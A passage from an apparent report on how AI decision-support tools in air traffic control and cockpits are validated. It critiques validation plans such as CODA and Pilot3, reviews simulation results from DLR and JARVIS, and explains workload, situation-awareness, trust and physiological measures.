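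The general part of the plan calls for comparing work with and without CODA. According to the chapters on the two simulations, the baseline runs without CODA come from two controllers in October, and the results come from four controllers in March. Both simulations use the same sector, simulator and traffic samples, which helps the comparison. But the plan does not require the two October controllers to return, so if the March group performs better, the cause could be the assistant, the individual controllers or their training. The week's timetable has no time for new baseline runs. It lists eleven measured runs, one fewer than the four controllers need to work all three traffic samples once each.

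Two of the performance criteria, capacity and cost efficiency, will also pass or fail together, because with one controller at one position, flights per hour and flights per controller-hour are the same number. That number depends mainly on the traffic sample, which the team chooses, and will hardly change unless controllers delay aircraft or turn them away.

CODA says openly that four controllers are enough to judge viability at TRL2 but too few for statistical significance, that the light version of the simulator restricts what the team can connect to it, and that time and budget limit the exercise to one week. The team rates the exercise's reliability and sensitivity as medium. Yet the same chapter marks all five objectives as "fully covered", which is hard to reconcile with these remarks. It also tells readers to treat limited integration as a shortcoming of the platform and the maturity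 level "rather than a limitation of the CODA system proposed", which may well be right, but nobody could know that before the runs.

### What TRL2 excuses

At TRL2, SESAR 3 JU asks a project to explain how benefits might arise and to make an initial assessment of the relevant indicators. It does not require quantitative results until TRL4. By that standard, four controllers, a light simulator and imitation AI tools are acceptable, as is the lack of a numerical target for fuel. The plan would have been clearer if it had presented fuel and cost as effects to estimate by reasoning, and kept pass-or-fail criteria for the questions that the exercises could test.

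Starting with nominal conditions is reasonable too, and steep rises in traffic put the assistant in the kind of situation it is meant for. But the plan should have specified which later stage would include tests with a failed sensor or a wrong prediction.

The plan also has weaknesses unrelated to maturity. Both the workshop and the March simulation cite a sixth objective that is missing from the main list. It may be left over from an earlier draft, but as the plan stands, the team could report on an objective that no reader can look up. The capacity indicator has one code in the list of criteria and another in the description of the March simulation. In several tables, a word processor's error message in Spanish appears where the cross-reference to the success criteria should be. Seven organisations reviewed the plan and SESAR 3 JU commented on it, but these faults remained. Correcting them,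 adding the missing research need and replacing the collision count would have taken perhaps a day, with no extra controllers or simulator time. A proper baseline would have taken more work because it needs simulator runs.

### Rewriting the capacity criterion

The CODA criterion for capacity says that en-route throughput per unit of time "is slightly improved in nominal conditions". A testable version could read as follows:

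Each of four controllers works two equivalent samples of steadily rising traffic with different call signs, one with CODA and one without. Two controllers start with CODA and two without. Each run ends when the controller rates workload at 8 out of 10 or two aircraft lose separation. Capacity is the number of aircraft handled in the last 15 minutes of the run. The result meets the criterion if the median gain with CODA is at least 10%, no controller's capacity falls, and no run with CODA ends in a loss of separation.

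Traffic rises until the controller reaches a limit, so the result depends on the controller and the assistant rather than on the length of a script. Each controller also serves as their own comparison, so the team no longer needs a borrowed baseline. The separation condition stops the team from counting extra traffic that the controller could not handle safely.

The 10% and the workload limit are placeholders. The service provider should set the required gain, since it knows what improvement would repay the cost, and controllers should help set the workload limit. If the median gain were 6%, the team would have to report that the result missed the criterion, but it could still argue that the gain justifies another exercise. Controllers would know when the assistant was on and might rate their workload generously, so the team would want to check the ratings against the sensor data.

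This version needs eight runs. The March timetable had eleven, so the team could have fitted it in by dropping most of the work on the other two traffic samples. Four people would still be too few to prove a capacity gain, but everyone would know beforehand what would count as a promising result.

### The Pilot3 plan

*D5.1 Verification and Validation plan* (Kuljanin, Prats and Delgado, 2021) sets out the chain more neatly. It is the plan for Pilot3, a project in the European aviation research programme Clean Sky 2 that developed software to help airline crews respond to flight disruptions. The software proposes alternative trajectories and estimates the cost and punctuality of each. Its main functions were meant to reach TRL4, so we would expect a stricter plan than CODA's.

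Pilot3's validation plan lists each research question in a table with its hypothesis, success criterion and method. One question is whether Pilot3's trajectories are realistic. To pass, they must come within 4% on fuel and 6% on time of those from an established flight-planning tool. Some difference is expected because the two tools use different models of aircraft performance. An earlier study had compared Pilot3's type of model with manufacturers' software and found errors of up to about 2.2% for fuel and 4.7% for time. The team set its limits somewhat higher because it expected disrupted flights to be harder to model. Readers can dispute that margin because the plan gives exact limits instead of allowing the trajectories to differ "slightly".

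For most questions of opinion, Kuljanin and colleagues require a majority of respondents to agree and nobody to choose "disagree" or "strongly disagree" on a six-point scale. This is better than a 60% agreement threshold alone, because one expert's serious objection can make the tool fail the criterion, and that expert may have seen a real hazard.

The plan also specifies the baselines for judging Pilot3's trajectories. Suppose the crew uses Pilot3 after a new forecast shows stronger headwinds. The new trajectory will probably burn more fuel than the original flight plan predicted, but the original plan would also burn more in those winds. The team therefore recalculates the original plan with the updated weather before comparing the two. It also uses a second baseline, which is what a pilot would typically do without the tool, such as speeding up when the flight is late.

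Pilot3's plan is weaker on the human side. Experts watch demonstrations of the interface, look at simulation results and fill in questionnaires, but no pilot makes decisions with the tool while flying a simulated aircraft. The experts' answers can show whether the display seems clear and useful, but not whether a crew under time pressure would choose well with it. The plan also lets the team change hypotheses and research questions as results come in. This suits software development in short cycles, but unless the team keeps the original wording and dates each change, readers cannot tell a prediction from an explanation written afterwards.

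The tidy layout did not prevent every error. One question is whether pilots find the way of interacting with the tool acceptable, but its criterion is whether information about variability helps them choose a trajectory. The same criterion appears in the next row, where it fits, so somebody probably copied it by mistake. A reviewer can catch this in seconds because the question and criterion are side by side. In the CODA plan, a reviewer has to compare three tables on different pages to find that the prediction models ended up under fuel and flight time.

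## Designing and running the exercise

CODA's plan starts with an online workshop, followed by a simulation with two controllers and then one with four. Most projects follow a similar path because a workshop costs less than a week in a full simulator and can reveal basic problems, such as an unreadable label, before that week begins. The table lists the usual techniques from least to most realistic.

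| Technique | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert workshop | Controllers discuss the concept | Forgotten tasks, false assumptions, objections | How anyone behaves under time pressure |
| Mock-up | Controllers look at or click through a draft display | Confusing symbols, missing information | Whether a busy controller would notice a proposal |
| Small simulation | One or two controllers work simplified traffic with a prototype | Faults in the prototype, rough effects on decisions | Coordination with colleagues and other sectors |
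| Full real-time simulation | Controllers work realistic traffic at complete workstations | How people, tool and procedure work together, including in staged failures | Behaviour after months of use, or with lives at stake |
| Shadow mode | The tool runs on live data, but operators do not act on it | Quality of the proposals on real traffic, reliability of the data | Whether operators would use the proposals well |
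| Live trial | Operators use the tool in their real work, usually within limits | Use in the actual job | Rare emergencies, or what would have happened without the tool |

CORDIS describes the early steps in TADA, a European project on teamwork between controllers and AI. The team met controllers in October 2024 to define the concept, held a workshop on human-AI teamwork and the display in January 2025, and reviewed a mock-up with controllers in June. By the end of its first year, it had run one of three planned validation exercises. A mock-up is easy to change, but people review it calmly and with their full attention. They may ask for three lines of explanation beside each proposal and then never read them in a busy simulation.

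Shadow mode has a different limitation. Suppose the heading tool runs for a month on live traffic while controllers work as usual. Engineers will learn how often it raises a false alarm and whether it copes with late or missing flight plans. But whenever a controller solves a conflict differently, nobody flies the tool's heading, so the engineers have to estimate its effect. If controllers can see the proposals, they may also start to follow them, and then the tool is no longer running in shadow mode. Hospitals use a similar arrangement, often called a silent trial.

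Validating a mature concept usually requires several techniques. EUROCONTROL (2026) presented fast-time simulations, real-time simulations and a flight test for integrating remotely piloted aircraft into controlled airspace, a concept at TRL6. A fast-time simulation runs faster than real time and has no live operators, so a team can test a collision-avoidance system in thousands of encounters. The team needs a real-time simulation to measure how long a real pilot and a real controller take to agree on a turn.

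### Setting up a real-time simulation

*Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise that illustrates the steps well, held in autumn 2023 at DLR, the German Aerospace Centre. Most European en-route sectors have two controllers, a radar controller who talks to the crews and a planner. Europe is short of controllers, so DLR tested whether one person with extra tools could handle the same traffic as a pair. The tools were not yet the AI partner eventually envisaged in the concept, but DLR had to solve the same design problems as in a trial of an AI tool.

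The team first set up a simulator with a display based on the operational system for German upper airspace, and chose a sector over north-west Germany that the participants did not know. The unfamiliar airspace probably made everyone perform worse, but Hunger and colleagues argue that it also makes the results easier to transfer, because they do not depend on one group's long experience of one sector.

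The team added six tools for the single controller. One highlighted aircraft that would be in conflict within five minutes, and another proposed new trajectories on request. A third automatically accepted requests from neighbouring sectors if they created no conflict. The others showed when aircraft were due to leave the sector, mapped forecast traffic density, and turned events such as sector entries into sounds. The single controller could also send common instructions to every aircraft by data link, as text messages instead of speech.

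The team then prepared two traffic samples, one at 40% and one at 80% of the sector's declared capacity, which is the maximum number of aircraft the provider allows in the sector over a set period. The team expected 80% in an unknown sector to feel like 100% in a familiar one, which is plausible but remains an assumption. Runs at the same traffic level had identical flight plans but different call signs, which kept the task the same and made controllers less likely to recognise it.

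People at other desks played the pilots and the neighbouring controllers. They followed a script that included failed communications, requests for a new altitude, a sick passenger and aircraft that climbed at the wrong rate. For most events the script gave a time window and several options instead of naming an aircraft, because nobody could predict what the controller would have done by then. The role-players were also told not to correct mistakes. A real crew would ask about a forgotten climb and a real neighbouring controller would telephone, so the exercise produced more errors than normal operations would. This makes the two set-ups easier to compare, but the error rates are a poor guide to those in real sectors.

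Some teams automate the simulated pilots, as the JARVIS team did for its controller exercise. The software behaves the same way in every run and needs no extra staff, but it is less useful when a controller does something the programmer did not expect.

Training took up the whole first day at DLR. Participants heard about the sector, then practised with both the standard system and the single-controller system. Teams sometimes skip practice with the standard system because controllers already know how to work without the new tool. But controllers may not know the simulator's standard display, and any difficulty they have with it will make the new tool look better.

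The measured runs followed over two days. In the reference scenario, or baseline, two controllers worked as radar controller and planner. In the solution scenario, one controller worked alone with the tools and data link. Including a planner made the baseline more realistic than most such simulations, which involve only the radar controller. Each run lasted an hour, and the team analysed 47 minutes of it, leaving out the end and the start, when traffic was still building up.

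Afterwards the team has to ask the controllers what happened. A log might record that a controller ignored a proposal for 20 seconds, but only the controller can explain that a crew had just asked for a repeat. It helps to replay the moment on the screen and speak to people one at a time before any group discussion, so that a confident colleague does not sway the others. The first results of the SESAR Joint Undertaking's conflict-resolution exercise came from debriefings after the runs. Controllers found that trajectory data sent down from the aircraft helped them judge possible losses of separation.

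### The order of the runs

Comparing different groups of controllers, as CODA's plan allowed, mixes the effect of the tool with differences between people. In a within-subjects design, each controller works both with and without the tool, so the team can compare the same person's results in both conditions. This design also needs fewer controllers, who are scarce.

People tested both with and without the tool improve with practice, which can bias the comparison. Suppose controllers take 60 seconds to solve a typical conflict in their first run and 54 in their second because they have got used to the simulator. If they all work without the tool first, a useless tool will seem to save six seconds. Fatigue late in the day can produce the opposite error.

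Counterbalancing deals with this by varying the order between participants. The following invented plan covers four controllers and two equally difficult traffic samples, A and B.

| Controller | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | With tool, sample A | Without tool, sample B |
| 2 | Without tool, sample A | With tool, sample B |
| 3 | With tool, sample B | Without tool, sample A |
| 4 | Without tool, sample B | With tool, sample A |

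The tool appears in two first runs and two second runs, and twice with each sample. If everyone is six seconds faster on their second run, the runs with and without the tool benefit equally. If sample B is slightly harder than A, that also affects both sets of runs equally.

This does not help when the effect of one condition carries over into the other. Controllers 1 and 3 have seen the tool's solutions and may imitate them once it is off, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. More practice beforehand reduces ordinary learning, but it won't prevent controllers from learning from the tool. The team can at least check for this by comparing the controllers who started with the tool with those who started without it.

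DLR used a 2 × 2 within-subjects design, which combines two traffic levels with two ways of working. In the published timetable, each member of a pair works a baseline run, a solution run, another baseline, another solution and a final baseline. A steady improvement across the two days would therefore help both conditions about equally. The team also varied the order of scenarios between pairs. It could not balance everything. Both controllers in a pair took a turn as radar controller in heavy traffic, but only one did so in light traffic. Each controller also worked the heavy traffic three times, twice in the baseline and once alone, so the design relied heavily on the changed call signs to keep controllers from recognizing the traffic.

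The problem of recognition is more acute in the JARVIS cockpit study. According to CORDIS, the study's 21 pilots went through taxiing and take-off, cruise, and preparation for landing in a simulator, once with the assistant and once without, while researchers tracked their eye movements and recorded their decisions. On the second run, a pilot who has already decided where to divert may only need to remember the answer. The team can vary the order of the runs, or change the details of the situation so that the old answer no longer works. DLR (2025) reported that the evaluation would follow over the next few weeks.

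### What DLR found about single controllers

Seven male controllers from Germany and Austria took part, with an average age of about 31 and between eight and nine years' experience. Six worked in pairs, and the seventh worked with an air traffic management expert. They completed 25 runs, 11 in the baseline and 14 alone.

The clearest difference between two controllers and one working alone was in separation. Hunger and colleagues counted seven cases in which two aircraft came too close, all with two controllers on duty. Six occurred in the seven baseline runs with heavy traffic and one in the four with light traffic.

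The count excludes cases in which the aircraft were at least 800 feet apart vertically, because radar altitudes may legally differ from assigned ones by 200 feet. This removed seven more cases, five of them from single-controller runs. The exclusion seems fair because every excluded pair was at least 988 feet apart, almost the required 1,000 feet, and no counted pair was more than 733 feet apart.

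Hunger and colleagues call the difference remarkable but not statistically significant. They think the conflict-highlighting tool may explain it, and that the extra capacity from data link may have helped. Their claim that the concept "leads to an increase in safety" is harder to accept, because the single controllers had conflict highlighting and the pairs did not. A pair with the same tool might also have had no infringements, and might have done better in other ways. The result is encouraging for the tools, but it can't establish that one controller is as safe as two.

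The workload measurements gave conflicting results. Controllers were prompted every three minutes to rate their workload from 1 to 5. The average was 2.39, which is fairly relaxed, with no significant difference between working alone and in a pair. Single controllers answered the prompt in 6.6 seconds on average, compared with 8.3 for those in pairs, perhaps because they had attention to spare or because they had no planner to talk to. In a separate questionnaire analysis, the DLR team found that controllers felt a higher workload when alone.

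In heavy traffic, time on the radio fell from about ten minutes to under one. But the team had given every aircraft data link in the solution runs, so almost all of this drop was predictable, because controllers who can send text messages speak less. The simulated crews also answered messages about as fast as they answered speech, whereas data link replies today usually take about two minutes. The simulation therefore left out the work a controller does during that wait, which is to remember the open instruction and keep checking the aircraft.

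The team used handovers as an indirect measure of situation awareness. Aircraft should leave a sector at the altitude agreed with the next one, and a controller who has lost track of them will let some leave at the wrong altitude. In heavy traffic, an average of 9.3 aircraft per run did so with one controller and 10 with two. In light traffic, the figures were 5.8 and 4.3. The team also ran both traffic samples with nobody controlling the aircraft, which produced 27 deviations in heavy traffic and 16 in light traffic. This baseline is useful because it shows how many deviations the controllers prevented, whether one or two were working.

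The light-traffic result is not significant and comes from only eight runs, because faults in the coordination system spoiled some of the data. Still, it points to the work that the concept takes away from a second person, the planner, whose main task is agreeing handovers. None of the six tools highlighted a wrong exit altitude. The designers can fix that weakness before the next exercise, and identifying it may be more useful at this stage than an overall verdict on safety.

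The efficiency figures deserve less weight. In heavy traffic, single controllers shortened the flights by a total of 21 nautical miles, or 0.04%, and estimated fuel burn fell by 4,010 kilograms. In light traffic, distance rose by 2 miles and fuel by 3,225 kilograms. Two extra miles cannot account for that much fuel, so something other than distance must have affected the estimates. Hunger and colleagues suggest individual differences between controllers, since the light-traffic baseline had fewer runs, but those differences should have affected distance as well.

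The team calculated its headline saving, a 40% gain in cost efficiency, rather than observing it. If a pair can handle 60 aircraft an hour and a single controller 48, the single controller handles 60% more than each member of the pair, so covering all the traffic takes roughly 40% fewer controller hours. The team acknowledges that this figure is theoretical and leaves out the price of the tools. It also concludes that the concept is feasible only under nominal conditions and up to the traffic level tested.

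A follow-up could separate the causes by adding runs in which two controllers have the tools and data link. Comparing these with the single-controller runs would show the provider how much the second controller improved performance. ENAC (2025) has since tested AI support for single controllers in another project, HYPERSOLVER. The four-day simulation in June 2025 included supervisors as well as controllers, and ENAC concluded that the roles, the interaction with the AI and the training all needed more work.

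### The extra condition in JARVIS

The JARVIS controller exercise avoids part of DLR's problem by including advice based on expert judgement as an intermediate step between conflict detection alone and AI advice. CORDIS lists TRL4 as the project's target for the controller assistant.

These conditions use two systems. TESLA, from Airbus Defence and Space, detects conflicts and calculates safe trajectories. CORA, the system under test, ranks TESLA's proposals by what controllers would prefer, using either expert rules or the AI. The AI therefore only has to rank solutions that TESLA has already calculated to be safe. ENAC's *JARVIS (SESAR 3 Research Project)* (2024) describes the campaign that collected the AI's training data from May to July 2024.

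Suppose controllers need a median of 40 seconds to solve a conflict with detection alone, 31 with the expert rules and 30 with the AI. A trial without the expert-rule condition would show only that the AI saves ten seconds, although advice from the expert rules saves nine. With both results, the provider might prefer the rules, which are easier to check and don't need retraining. If controllers took 39 seconds with the expert rules and 30 with the AI, the case for machine learning would be much stronger.

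ENAC's two announcements differ on what the controllers saw in the reference runs, and this affects how to interpret the comparison. ENAC first described the reference as conflict detection only, then two weeks later as TESLA's own features, which include proposed trajectories. If controllers could already see those proposals, moving to the expert rules tests only the value of ranking them; otherwise, it tests the proposals and the ranking together.

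It is also unclear how many participants count towards the validation. ENAC at first called the session of 3–7 March 2025 the first validation session, with three more controllers to follow later that month. It then called the early session a dry run and the session of 24–28 March the first real validation. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports eight controllers in March, which suggests five in the early session and three in the later one. If so, the team has to decide whether to count the first five, because a dry run is meant to find faults, and if the team fixed any afterwards, the two groups tested slightly different systems.

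Eight participants also cannot be divided evenly among the six possible orders of three conditions. The team planned a further session in May with additional controllers, so it may have been able to correct the imbalance.

ENAC promised results by the end of 2025, and the project was due to finish in May 2026, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *JARVIS* page. Neither that page nor ENAC's announcements give any performance figures. ENAC mentions early insights into usability, reliability and trust but doesn't describe them, and Unmanned Airspace quotes SESAR as saying it was too early for even provisional outcomes. JARVIS is a good example of how to design a comparison, but it is not yet evidence that AI advice helps controllers.

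### Digital twins

DLR's 25 runs came to less than 20 hours of analysed traffic. A tool that fails once in a thousand hours would probably have shown no failures in that time. Developers can test a tool on far more traffic with a digital twin, a computer model of a particular real system, built from that system's data and checked against it. A twin of an air traffic sector has the actual routes and boundaries, and its aircraft should climb and turn much as the real ones do.

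*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* cites work on a twin of Britain's en-route airspace in which developers can train AI agents and test them. The twin is probabilistic, meaning that it represents uncertainty, so flights of the same type don't all behave identically. This matters for a conflict tool because two aircraft of the same type can reach an altitude a minute apart if one is heavier.

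*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) uses a digital twin to test an AI agent that looks for conflict-free paths for all the aircraft in a sector at once. Each aircraft is limited to predefined routes, so the agent doesn't have to consider every possible heading. It tries a combination of routes, backs up when two paths conflict, and tries another. The preliminary evidence comes from tests in the twin and from reviews by expert controllers. It makes sense to use both because a plan that keeps aircraft apart in the twin may still be one that a controller can see would be impossible to explain to a colleague taking over the sector.

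Neither test shows how a controller would work with the agent's proposals. Testing that requires controllers at a workstation connected to the twin, which makes the exercise a real-time simulation again. The twin still improves the exercise by supplying realistic traffic. Developers can also search thousands of simulated hours for the few situations in which the tool performs badly and give those to the controllers.

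A twin can make a tool look more accurate than it is if the two share a model. If both predict climbs with the same equations, the tool's predictions will be nearly perfect in the twin but will share the twin's errors in real airspace. An agent that trains in the twin may similarly learn its quirks. Developers can reduce the risk by testing on days of traffic that they kept out of training and by comparing the twin with flights they did not use to build it. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* cites a separate framework by Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of the UK twin. Such assurance is sensible before anyone relies on the twin as evidence.

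### From the simulator to real flights

DARWIN, another European project, has developed an AI assistant for pilots and tested it in flight trials. The assistant is meant to help airlines fly with one pilot at the controls for part of a flight, and eventually for all of it. DLR's *DARWIN* page states that the trials proved the assistant's capabilities in real operational scenarios and confirmed that it can reduce workload, improve situation awareness and safely support flying with fewer pilots.

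Flight tests expose the assistant to conditions that simulators tend to omit or simplify, such as noisy radio calls, vibration, glare on the display and sensors that disagree. Controlled comparisons are hard in flight because a pilot can't repeat an approach without the assistant in the same weather and traffic. Emergencies such as engine fires are also too dangerous to stage. Teams therefore tend to compare conditions and rehearse emergencies in the simulator, then use flights to check that the assistant still works in the air.

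The claims about DARWIN go further than such flights can easily support. DLR's summary does not give the number of pilots, the workload scores or the comparison behind them. A few successful flights could well show that the assistant works and that pilots like it, but showing that it safely supports a single pilot is a much larger task, because the danger lies in rare events, such as the pilot falling ill. CORDIS's *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload & Increasing collaboratioN* lists the project's final validation plan among its public documents, so readers can at least look up what the team set out to test.

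Comparisons are similarly difficult in live trials on the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, introduced an AI tool called SMART over Washington, DC, on 21 September 2026. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) reports that by mid-November the tool had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, and that the FAA was extending it to all 22 of its control centres. The savings may be real, but each aircraft flew only one route, so the ten minutes must be based on an estimate of how long the other route would have taken.

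The FAA could get a better comparison from a staged introduction. It plans to demonstrate its new air traffic management software first in high-level en-route airspace and to expand as it validates the process, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*. A provider could choose at random which of several similar sectors receive a tool first and use the others as a comparison group for a few months. If it started with sectors that volunteered, the results would also reflect their enthusiasm.

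## Measuring the operator and the joint performance

When DLR compared one controller with two, the separation between aircraft, self-rated workload and handover altitudes each gave a different impression of how well the controllers coped. Trials of AI advice have the same difficulty because no simulator can directly record how well an operator and an AI work together. Teams therefore combine operators' ratings, test questions, physiological signals, traffic records and expert judgement.

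### Workload

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a run, the controller rates six aspects of the work from 0 to 100. The controller then goes through all 15 possible pairs of aspects and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. An aspect's weight is the number of times the controller picked it. Here is an invented example for a busy run with the heading tool:

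| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Performance (0 = perfect, 100 = failure) | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Effort | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | | 15 | 920 |

Dividing 920 by 15 gives a score of 61.3. Many teams skip the paired comparisons and average the six ratings, which here gives 48.3. The two methods differ by 13 points for the same person and run, so the validation plan has to specify which one to use. The performance scale is also easy to misread because a high rating means poor performance. If this controller had marked 70 to mean "good", the weighted score would have risen by 8 points.

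No NASA-TLX score marks the point at which work becomes dangerous, so the questionnaire is most useful for comparing the same people with and without a tool. Operators also rate the run as a whole, so a controller who was overloaded for four minutes out of 50 may still give moderate ratings.

Instantaneous self-ratings can catch peaks in workload. A prompt appears every few minutes, and the controller answers with a number, often from 1 to 5. Averaging the ratings can hide the peaks, since eight ratings of 2 and two of 5 average only 2.6. Analysts should therefore report the highest ratings too. They should also count unanswered prompts, because controllers are most likely to ignore a prompt when they are busiest.

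The wording of the prompt also matters. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope via PID-LASSO* (2026), a study of professional controllers at ENAC, calls its one-minute prompt an "Instant Self-Assessment", the usual name for a workload scale, but the prompt asked whether controllers were satisfied with how they were managing the traffic. A 5 meant high satisfaction, whereas on the usual scale it means overload.

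### Situation awareness

The classic test of situation awareness is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the screens and asks the controller questions such as where each aircraft is and which two will come into conflict next. The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's record. When an AI tool is being tested, the most informative questions are about the aircraft it has been handling, since the controller is most likely to have stopped following those.

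SAGAT interrupts the work, and its scores depend on memory. A controller who doesn't remember an aircraft's altitude may still know exactly where to find it on the screen, which is often good enough in real work. Each freeze yields only a few answers, so the team needs many freezes, and it can't freeze live traffic.

An alternative is to ask the controller questions while the work continues and the display stays visible. The controller can look up the answer, so response time is also part of the measurement. *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* recorded answers and response times in a tower simulator, along with eye movements and heart-rate variability. A slow answer may mean that the controller had lost track of the aircraft, or only that a pilot was talking at the time.

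In the short form of the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators give their own ratings, from 1 to 7, of three things: the demand on their attention (D), their supply of attention (S) and their understanding of the situation (U). The score is U − (D − S). Suppose a controller rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 5, for a score of 4. With the tool, demand drops to 3 and the score rises to 7, even though the controller's ratings of understanding and supply haven't changed. A team that reports lower workload and higher SART scores may therefore be counting one effect twice.

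### Trust and acceptance

In trust questionnaires, operators rate how far they agree with statements such as "I can rely on the advice", and in acceptance questionnaires they report whether they would use the tool. The answers help predict whether people will use the tool, but a higher trust score is not necessarily better, because high trust in a poor tool is dangerous. Only operators' responses to good and bad advice can show whether their trust is justified.

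A single questionnaire at the end of the day is also a poor way to measure controllers' trust. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) found that controllers continuously reassess how far they can trust colleagues, institutions and tools. A controller might trust the heading tool all morning, see it miss a thunderstorm at noon and give it a middling score at five o'clock. Short ratings after particular events would show when trust changed and why.

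Questions about explanations can also miss why operators trust an agent. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers watch two types of AI agent direct simulated traffic. The controllers considered it essential to see how the agents made decisions, but their trust also depended on whether the agents' actions looked professionally competent and made sense in a live operation. These findings are preliminary, and the controllers watched the agents rather than worked with them.

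TRUSTY, a SESAR project, studied trust in AI for remote towers, where controllers watch an airfield through cameras. ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes a simulator trial that 17 expert controllers completed in early March 2025. They handled pushback, taxiing and take-off at Toulouse-Blagnac airport by radio. At the same time, they supervised the small aerodrome of Muret-Lherm, where AI detected events from video and sound and the controllers had no direct contact with pilots. The split makes sense because a quiet airfield is easy to neglect when a busy one needs attention. The team wanted to know how the AI's transparency and explanations affected trust under several operating modes.

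ENAC stated that the experiment was not about measuring controllers' performance. Its results can therefore show what makes controllers trust the system, but higher trust would not establish that they spotted more runway incursions. TRUSTY also recorded brain activity and skin conductance and, according to CORDIS, turned them into indices of workload, stress, vigilance and acceptance. The acceptance index needs the most justification, because skin conductance rises with arousal, which either an impressive or an alarming AI could cause.

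CORDIS's summary describes the improvements the project expects in safety, capacity and situation awareness, but reports no measured gains. It gives the system's readiness level as low and leaves adjusting explanations to trust in real time for later research. CORDIS's *Project Results* lists a validation report with qualitative and quantitative assessments, which is the place to look for the effect of each operating mode.

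A separate experiment at ENAC did compare explained with unexplained advice. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) tested 11 expert controllers, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm proposed solutions to conflicts, with or without a heat map as explanation. With the heat map, brain activity indicated lower workload, and both groups were more willing to use the system. Students reported a greater effect on their work than experts did. Cartocci and colleagues also warn that complicated or redundant explanations may raise workload instead. Lower workload and greater willingness to use the system are good reasons to keep developing the explanation, but they don't show that it helped participants notice bad solutions.

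### Physiological signals

Ratings interrupt the operator and depend on honest self-knowledge. Physiological recordings avoid both problems and yield a value every second or so. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope via PID-LASSO*, the workload index is

workload = frontal theta power ÷ parietal upper-alpha power.

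Theta and alpha are slow brain rhythms. During demanding mental work, theta at the front of the head tends to strengthen and alpha further back tends to weaken, so the ratio of theta to alpha goes up. Because the rhythms differ between people, the team set the frequency bands for each controller from a one-minute recording with eyes closed.

These numbers are less objective than they look. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope via PID-LASSO* dropped three of its 20 controllers because their data were corrupted. In the rest, movement, muscle activity and other disturbances spoiled about a fifth of the one-second segments, and the team filled the gaps with synthetic values generated from the good data. It also standardised each index, so a value shows how far a reading is from the average but doesn't establish whether the workload is safe.

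The same study measures effort by frontal theta alone, which is also the numerator of the workload ratio. If frontal theta rises, both indices tend to rise, and their different names may lead a reader to take this for two separate findings.

Eye trackers record where someone looks, for how long and in what order. They can show whether a controller looked at both aircraft before accepting the AI's proposal, but not whether the controller noticed them. A new display also changes gaze patterns simply because the information has moved. Some teams train a model to estimate situation awareness from eye movements and heartbeat. *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* labelled each stretch of data with the result of the nearest probe question, so any weakness in the questions also affects the labels.

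Recording several kinds of evidence at once is safer than relying on one. In *A multimodal and signals fusion approach*, controllers read out a stress rating over the radio every five minutes while sensors recorded brain, heart and skin signals. Experts sat behind the controllers and rated both their stress and how efficiently they managed the traffic. If a controller reports a 2 and the other measures suggest a 4, the team can ask about that discrepancy in the debriefing.

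### Task outcomes

The simulator's log records the outcomes. Loss of separation is the most serious outcome, but it is often too rare to compare two conditions with. The closest distance between each pair of aircraft is more informative, because it distinguishes 5.2 miles from 9 miles, which both count as "no loss". Very large distances are not ideal, though, since they usually mean longer flights.

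Delay and extra distance measure the burden that the solutions place on airlines. Both depend heavily on the traffic sample, and a tool can reduce them by cutting separation margins, so analysts have to interpret them alongside separation.

Response time is easy to misread. If controllers accept proposals in four seconds with a new display and nine with the old one, the new display may be clearer, or controllers may have stopped checking. The team can find out by examining eye movements and how controllers responded to bad proposals. It should also define when timing starts and ends, because the time from a proposal appearing to a mouse click is different from the time from a conflict becoming detectable to the aircraft turning.

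### Why the measures disagree

Suppose average NASA-TLX workload scores fall from 61 to 45 with the heading tool, but controllers resolve conflicts no sooner and keep aircraft the same distance apart. The tool could still be beneficial. Experienced controllers maintain their performance in heavy traffic by working harder, so the tool may reduce their effort without changing the outcome. If so, they should have spare capacity, which the team can test by adding traffic. If performance collapses at the same traffic level as without the tool, the lower scores may reflect only that the tool is pleasant to use.

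Excellent workload ratings may also mean that controllers are paying less attention, which can go unnoticed until something goes wrong. A person who mainly watches a reliable system has little to do, and vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events, tends to decline. A team that suspects this needs to compare runs with very different amounts of automation. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, 14 Italian controllers wore EEG electrodes in a simulator that either automated much of the work or left most tasks to them. A cheaper check for the heading tool would be to use SAGAT questions and an unannounced failure late in a quiet run.

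Measures of mental state also do not always change together. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reported that CODA's assistant improved vigilance and reduced stress in its four-controller simulation without significantly changing mental workload. He attributed the unchanged workload to the controllers having to learn the system and monitor the aircraft that the AI was managing. Both explanations are plausible. The effort of learning will pass with practice, but the monitoring will remain because it is part of the job that CODA creates.

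### The Human-Machine Performance Envelope

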